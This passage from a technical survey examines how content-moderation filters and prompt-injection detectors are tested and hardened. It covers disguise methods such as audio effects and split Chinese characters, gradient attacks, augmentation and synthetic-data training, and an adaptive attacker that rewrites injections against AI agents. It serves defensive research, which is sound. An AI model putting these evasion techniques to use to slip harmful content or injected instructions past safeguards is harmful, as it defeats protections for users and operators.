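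Most of these effects are available in free editing software, and people can apply them without knowing anything about machine learning. The tests were small, though, using 33 to 99 original recordings for each service and type of content.

Wang and colleagues retrained a published voice-safety model from the games company Roblox, this time including altered harmless clips in both the training data and the test. The paper's summary gives an EFR of "nearly 0%" after retraining, but the detailed results are less favourable. Most EFRs fell to 10% or less, while the model still missed 15% of sexual clips with ring modulation and 40% of insults with boosted bass.

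After retraining, false alarms on altered harmless clips rose from at most 5% for any one effect to as much as 10%. The test used about 20 harmless clips for most effects, so these percentages correspond to roughly 4 false alarms in 300 clips before retraining and 12 afterwards. The counts are small, but they suggest that retraining may increase false alarms, which the text and picture studies did not measure. The increase occurred even though the training data included altered harmless clips, so retraining on toxic clips alone might have raised false alarms further.

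### Language models as moderators

Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, and it stopped taking requests from new users after February, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it is closing the service partly because AI has advanced and fewer customers need a separate tool for this task. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat the MTTM test on Perspective. Researchers in other fields will also lose a common measure of toxicity, a problem that Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Bye Bye Perspective API*.

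General-purpose language models can also moderate content. They were trained on far more misspelled text than small classifiers were, but they still make many of the same mistakes. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of original and disguised Chinese messages. The paper doesn't call this metamorphic testing, but the logic is the same, since a model's verdict should not change when only the way a message is written changes.

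They disguised characters in two ways. The first splits a character into its parts, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口. The second replaces the parts with similar shapes from another script, here the Japanese カロ. Two annotators who saw the altered characters without surrounding text identified the originals 99% of the time. The assumption that the meaning survives is therefore better supported here than in the earlier studies, which relied on average ratings.

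Across 176,916 comparisons, 24.3% of the models' correct verdicts became wrong after the messages were disguised. The share of harmful messages they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other messages they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. An EFR computed only from toxic seeds would have counted only the missed harmful messages.

The 24.3% figure should be read with caution, because overall accuracy fell by only 5 points. The models chose among four labels, and on a balanced part of the test they agreed with the reference labels only about 65% of the time before any disguise. At that accuracy, losing 24.3% of the correct verdicts would lower accuracy by about 16 points, so the disguises must also have turned wrong verdicts into right ones for about 11% of the messages. Many of these verdicts were evidently borderline, and any change to the message might have changed them.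 The human annotators often disagreed about the labels too.

The researchers also varied which words they disguised. The models lost 22.7% of their correct answers when only the words that mattered to the verdict were disguised, and 18.4% when only the other words were. A human moderator would be unlikely to change a verdict because irrelevant words were written strangely. Warning the models about disguised characters helped very little. In the balanced part of the test, it raised the share of correct verdicts that stayed correct from 76.2% to 77.6% for characters from other scripts, and from 83.6% to 84.6% for separated parts.

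Broader tests of language models show how much the method depends on valid relations. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier work, including MTTM's, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two open models, covering tasks such as question answering and sentiment analysis. On average, the models violated the relations in 18% of tests. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand and found that many were not model errors. They report a rate of around 60% but label it as both true positives and false positives, so either about 40% or about 60% of the checked violations were false alarms.

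*From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article from the same research group, gives some reasons, including that a misspelling can create a different word and that two differing answers can both be acceptable. The second problem affects moderation less, because its verdicts come from a short list, but the first applies in full. The article adds that a failed test of ordinary software leads the developer to a line of code, whereas the cause of a language model's failure may lie anywhere in billions of parameters. A developer can add a filter or reword the instructions without knowing whether either change fixed the cause.

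### Compared with gradient search

A metamorphic test applies the same list of changes to any model and takes one query per test case, unlike a gradient attack. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on research models for audio. The table gives the share of toxic clips that each method got past the model.

| Method | Access needed | English model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | parameters | 90.5% | 88.5% |
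| Single gradient-sign step | parameters | 79.1% | 85.6% |
| MTAM, average | verdicts | 57.2% | 41.4% |
| Boundary attack | verdicts | 35.0% | 29.9% |
| ZOO attack | scores | 10.5% | 25.3% |

PGD found far more failures than MTAM, so an operator who ran only the metamorphic test would underestimate how fragile the model was. But running only PGD would not show that turning up the bass, with no other change, got 96.8% of abusive clips past the English research model, a higher rate than PGD's average.

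MTAM's advantage over the two query attacks is less convincing. Both attacks ran for only ten rounds, to match PGD, but query attacks usually need far more. The comparison shows that MTAM is better for an attacker who can send only a few queries, but not how well the model would withstand one who can send thousands.

The MTTM study makes a similar comparison with two attacks that search for replacement words without gradients. One evaded a BERT abuse classifier 65.0% of the time and took 605 times as long as MTTM, and the other evaded it 47.8% of the time and took 73 times as long. Wang and colleagues compare these rates with the EFRs above 85% that most of their relations achieved, but they measured those EFRs on a different, published classifier. The two attacks were probably run on the classifier that Wang's team trained, on which the eleven single alterations they report had EFRs between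 12.0% and 76.2%. If so, the more successful attack had a higher rate than seven of the eleven, and MTTM's clear advantage was speed.

Metamorphic tests can also understate the danger from a user who simply keeps trying. The published EFRs treat each alteration separately, but a user whose first disguise fails can try another. If $S$ is the set of seeds and $T$ the list of alterations, the share of seeds that such a user can get through is

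$$E_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max_{t\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[f(t(x))=\text{harmless}\big]\;\ge\;\max_{t\in T}\text{EFR}_t .$$

The bracket is 1 if the filter passes seed $x$ after alteration $t$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose two alterations each have an EFR of 50%. A user who has both gets half of the messages through if the alterations work on the same messages, and all of them if they work on different ones. Testers already have the data to calculate $E_{\text{any}}$, which would be closer to what a determined user can achieve than either the average or the maximum EFR. AutoAttack combines its four attacks in the same way.

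Even $E_{\text{any}}$ covers only the alterations on the list, and users keep inventing others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MTTM's relations will go out of date and recommend repeating the whole process, from collecting real messages to retraining. The operator is then responding to disguises that already exist, which is easier than anticipating every possible one. But the next round depends most on the messages the filter missed, which the operator has to find through users' complaints or random checks.

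## Data augmentation as a defence

Retraining a filter on the disguises it missed, as in the MTTM study, is a form of data augmentation. Developers also use augmentation to prepare image classifiers for noise and blur, and to provide more images for adversarial training. These uses protect against different things, and a gain in one may not carry over to another.

### Random corruption and AugMix

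A camera's pictures may be noisy, blurred or foggy without anyone attacking it. Training a network on noisy and blurred pictures may not prepare it for other corruptions, because networks tend to memorise the particular ones they train on. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu et al., 2019) cites a study in which training on some kinds of blur did not help with others. The paper's own method gives the network so much variety in training that memorising becomes difficult.

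AugMix makes three altered versions of each training picture. It applies between one and three randomly chosen operations to each, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing the number of colour levels. It then blends the three versions with each other and with the original:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original, $c_i(x)$ is the $i$-th altered version, the weights $w_i$ are random and add up to 1, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the original and 40, 100 and 160 in the altered versions. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the versions blend to 82. If $m$ is 0.6, the final value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 82 = 92.8. A long chain of operations can distort a picture beyond recognition, and the blending prevents this.

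The method makes two such blends of each picture and penalises the network for treating them differently from the original. The training loss is

$$L(p_0,y)+\lambda\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{k=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{3}(p_0+p_1+p_2)$$

where $p_0$ contains the network's predicted probabilities for the original, $p_1$ and $p_2$ those for the two blends, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the penalty is zero when all three predictions agree.

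Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression. They excluded from training every operation that overlapped with these corruptions, so all 15 were new to the network. The table gives error rates averaged over four network designs. CutMix is an older augmentation that pastes part of one picture into another.

| Training | Error, unaltered pictures | Error, corrupted pictures |
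|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% |

AugMix more than halved the errors on corrupted pictures without reducing accuracy on unaltered ones. For one network, random operations alone reduced the error on corrupted pictures from 26.9% to 17.0%, adding blending reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency penalty reduced it to 11.2%. On ImageNet, AugMix also slightly reduced the error on unaltered photographs, from 23.9% to 22.4%.

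The main drawback is extra computation, because the network has to process three versions of every picture. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) reports that this takes three times as many network evaluations as other blending methods. Developers also have to choose operations that keep the label correct. Hendrycks and colleagues show a picture of a bird whose correct species label may change when its colours change.

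Adversarial training looks weak in the table mostly because it greatly increased errors on unaltered pictures. Corruption added 9.9 points to its error rate, compared with 23.6 for standard training and 7.4 for AugMix. Training against worst-case changes therefore gave some protection against random ones.

### Why a search can succeed where random tests fail

Hendrycks and colleagues did not test AugMix against an attacker who searches for errors, and its results on random corruption can't be used to predict how well it would perform against one.

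Suppose an image filter wrongly accepts 1% of random variants of a forbidden picture. An operator who tests one variant of each picture records 99% accuracy. If the variants fail independently, an attacker who can test 200 of them finds one that works with probability

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%.$$

Now suppose augmentation reduces the error rate to 0.1%. The same attacker succeeds only 18% of the time, but one who can test 2,000 variants still succeeds 86% of the time. Cutting the average error rate tenfold means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts. That may be enough if the service closes accounts after a few violations, but it helps little if attackers can run the filter on their own computer.

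As in the agent contests, the attempts may not be independent. If the filter accepts every variant of one picture in a hundred and no variant of the others, its average error is also 1%, but an attacker with any of the other 99 pictures gains nothing from trying again. Average error alone doesn't show whether a filter's errors are independent or concentrated in a few pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues had 75 corrupted versions of each test picture (15 corruptions at five strengths), but they report average errors, not the share of pictures that the network classified correctly in all 75 versions.

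An attacker with access to a linear model's gradients can take a gradient-sign step, in which the small shifts to the features all push the score in the same direction. If the attacker instead moves each of the $n$ features up or down at random by the same amount, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ when the weights are of similar size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so in such a model the gradient-sign step moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random change. A model can therefore pass every random test at a given strength and still fail against a gradient-based search at the same strength.

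### Augmentation within adversarial training

Adversarial training already includes a search for harmful perturbations, so the role of augmentation is to vary the images from which that search starts.

More variety helps against robust overfitting, in which a network undergoing adversarial training keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training pictures but eventually gets worse at resisting attacks on new ones. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 400 passes through the data. Its accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 54.4% after 91 passes and fell to 45.3% by the end. Developers usually stop training early to limit this loss.

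Several teams tried stronger augmentation and found that it did not beat early stopping. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got it to work by adding weight averaging, which keeps a running average $\theta'$ of the network's parameters $\theta$ and uses it as the finished model:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With $\tau$ = 0.999, each training step contributes a thousandth of the new average. Averaging many versions of the network works best when they are equally good but make different mistakes. CutMix provides such versions. In one training run, three versions had about the same total score on 10,000 pictures, but each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. Without CutMix, the later versions had overfitted, and including them in the average did harm. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial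 Robustness* (2021) similarly reports that CutMix prevents robust overfitting, whereas Cutout, which blanks out part of a picture, does not.

Rebuffi and colleagues raised robust accuracy by about three points by combining CutMix with weight averaging. Larger networks also became more accurate on unaltered images, but the smallest network they tested, ResNet-18, lost 2.6 points of accuracy on those images while gaining 1.8 points of robust accuracy.

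### Synthetic pictures

Larger gains came from training on artificial pictures. A diffusion model is an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. Researchers can train one on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and have it produce millions more. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) reports gains of up to 7.5 points over earlier work and finds diffusion models much more useful for this than generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator.

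Wang and colleagues replaced the 2021 generator with a newer one and left the rest of the training almost unchanged. For their smaller runs, they generated five million pictures, scored them with an ordinary classifier and kept the best fifth of each class. Each training batch then contained 30% real and 70% synthetic pictures. The table shows progress on CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit, with the same network design throughout.

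| Training data | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real pictures, 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Real pictures with CutMix, 2021 | 87.3% | 60.1% |
| 100 million synthetic pictures, 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million better synthetic pictures, 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Robust and ordinary accuracy rise together in the table, so augmentation reduced the usual trade-off between them. It also nearly eliminated robust overfitting. With a million synthetic images, Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between the best robust accuracy reached during training and the final one.

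The quality of the generated images mattered as well as their number. When the researchers cut the generator's steps from 20 to 5, its images became much less like the real ones, and a smaller network's robust accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.8%.

Once synthetic images were plentiful, CutMix no longer improved robust accuracy, which was 62.8% with CutMix and 63.4% with ordinary cropping and flipping. This suggests that CutMix had mainly made up for a shortage of training images rather than teaching the network about pasted patches. An augmentation's name is therefore not a reliable indication of which attacks it protects against.

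Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the limits of this approach. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts and qualities of synthetic data, fitted curves to the results, and used the curves to plan a larger run. Their best network, trained with 300 million synthetic pictures, reached about 74%. But the curves level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. The researchers estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

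People also reached only about 90% in a small test on pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best network. The original label no longer fitted roughly one picture in ten; in one case, for example, a horse no longer looked like a horse. The usual assumption that a change of 8/255 leaves the content intact therefore does not always hold for these small pictures, and part of the remaining gap is a fault in the benchmark. Extrapolating the curves this far beyond the data is uncertain, but their agreement with the human results makes the extrapolation more believable.

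Synthetic data remains the basis of the best methods. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) still describe Wang and colleagues' recipe as the state of the art. They extend it by also training the classifier to form internal features similar to those of the diffusion model. They report consistent gains in ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The extension adds no computation once the classifier is in use.

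The best results require longer training and larger networks, which add to the already heavy computation of adversarial training. They also don't show that a classifier resists attacks outside the perturbation set. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an attack that changes only hue and saturation and can reduce a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

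### Training on paraphrased attacks

For text, developers can use augmentation to imitate attackers. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) did this for prompt injection in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*. Their detector checks each sentence an AI agent is about to read, such as those in an email, and deletes any it classifies as malicious. It bases this classification on the sentence itself and on how much the sentence changes the meaning of the user's request and the surrounding text.

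The researchers trained the detector on examples written by a language model, then had another model paraphrase the malicious instructions. They asked for three rewrites in each of seven styles, put each rewrite back into its original document, and trained the detector further on a weighted mixture:

$$L_{\text{total}}=\alpha\,L_{\text{paraphrased}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{original}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the disguised attacks. The paraphrases were the same for every value of $\alpha$ and were not optimised against the detector.

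The test used an adaptive attacker, a program called AutoDojo, which had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each injection over six rounds based on how the defended agent had responded to the previous version. The table gives results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on two benchmarks of simulated tasks. AgentDojo's tasks resemble the training data, while AgentDyn's are longer and involve unfamiliar tools and goals. The columns for completed tasks cover runs without an attack.

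| Detector | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks succeeding | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| No paraphrases | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| $\alpha$ = 0.001 | 58.8% | 8.1% | 27.8% | 10.4% |
| $\alpha$ = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| $\alpha$ = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

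Most of the protection came from the detector itself. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.01 then roughly halved the successful attacks on AgentDojo and cut them by more than a third on AgentDyn. The share of tasks completed fell by about eight percentage points on AgentDojo and two on AgentDyn. At 0.05, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but the agent completed hardly any AgentDyn tasks, and an agent that does so little is also hard to misuse. The detector had presumably deleted too many harmless sentences.

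The trade-off between security and usefulness also varied by type of task. Banking tasks gained security with almost no loss of usefulness, while tasks on the programming site GitHub lost much of their usefulness for little added security. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing $\alpha$ separately for each application.

A detector can also stop more attacks by deleting more sentences of every kind. To check for this, the researchers took the original detector and changed only the probability threshold at which it deletes a sentence. When they lowered this threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, the detector let 6.9% of AgentDyn attacks through, about the same as training with $\alpha$ = 0.01, but the agent completed only 18.3% of its tasks instead of 26.1%. This suggests that the detector learned more from the paraphrases than to delete more sentences. On AgentDojo, though, the lower threshold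 did about as well as a small amount of paraphrase training.

These differences are not very reliable. Raising the threshold to 0.75 should have made the detector delete fewer harmless sentences, but completed AgentDyn tasks fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. The threshold results and the row without paraphrases appear to come from a single trained detector, while the rows with paraphrases are averages over three, so even a ten-point gap between the two groups might be due to chance.

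Liu and colleagues also trained the detector without paraphrases, instead applying a gradient-sign step to the vector that represents each malicious sentence. The altered vectors need not correspond to any real text. With $\alpha$ = 0.01, 4.2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 6.9% on AgentDyn. This was nearly as good as with paraphrases, and the agent's task completion rate was about one percentage point lower on each benchmark.

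In the Windows malware experiment, by contrast, training on altered vectors gave almost no protection against AIMED. The results probably differ because the text model places sentences with similar meanings near each other, so a small step in any direction may resemble a rewording. Malware features lack this arrangement, and one edit to a program can move its vector a long way. Gradient-based training may therefore help against realistic attackers where the features capture what an attacker has to preserve.

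The defence needs little computation compared with adversarial training on images. The developer generates the paraphrases once and retrains only a small network, and the defended agent takes about as long to run as an undefended one. However, the attacker in the test was fairly weak, with only six rounds of rewriting compared with hundreds of attempts per scenario in the agent contests.

### A test that could support a claim of improvement

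A developer who retrains a filter on disguised inputs and then tests it on more inputs disguised the same way will nearly always find an improvement. To show that the filter is more secure, the test has to rule out several other explanations for that improvement.

The developer should hold out whole families of transformations from training, not just individual examples. A text filter trained on Greek look-alike letters and tested on Cyrillic ones is tested on essentially the same trick. It would be better to train the filter on look-alike letters and extra spaces, then test it on sound-alike words and translations. The developer should repeat this with different families held out, because a held-out family may happen to resemble one used in training. Google's obfuscation test for images works similarly.

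The attacker then needs a chance to adapt to the retrained filter, because replaying old attacks only shows that the filter has learned to catch those attacks. PIGuard, one of the detectors that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo, but 26.7% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could adapt. The developer should set the same limits on queries, flagged queries and working time for attacks on the original and retrained filters, and report the share of inputs for which the attacker found any variant that worked.

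The test should also include harmless inputs, some of them with the same alterations as the attacks, which the MTTM study left out. The fairest comparison sets both filters to the same false-alarm rate before counting the attacks they miss. For the prompt-injection detector, changing the threshold made the rates approximately equal.

Finally, the developer should stop changing the filter on a chosen date and test it on real attacks carried out after that date. Held-out families contain only disguises that a researcher thought of. Later attacks may include other disguises, and each disguise appears as often as attackers actually use it. The developer has to collect these attacks by some means other than the filter, because the filter would leave out the ones it missed.

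The table compares some of the retraining studies with these conditions.

| Study | Unfamiliar changes | Attacker adapts after training | Harmless or unaltered inputs | Later real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Synthetic pictures (Wang and colleagues) | No | Yes, within the same limit | Yes | No |
| MTTM | No | No | Unaltered only | No |
| Audio moderation (MTAM) | No | No | Yes, including altered | No |
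| REPLICANT | New code fragments of the same kind | Yes | Yes | Later malware, not chosen for evasion |
| Paraphrased injections (Liu and colleagues) | New tasks and wording | Yes | Yes, as completed tasks | No |

None of these studies meets all four conditions. REPLICANT comes closest, but its hardened detectors still failed against most attacks when the attacker had code fragments that the training had not covered.

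The last condition is the hardest to meet because it requires time and a supply of genuine attacks. A small supply now exists for prompt injection. Researchers could train a detector on the malware comments that Talos collected up to the end of 2025 and test it on those from 2026. They would first have to remove duplicates, because a detector that had memorised a comment from 2025 would also catch its copies from 2026, and the test would overstate its ability to detect new attacks.
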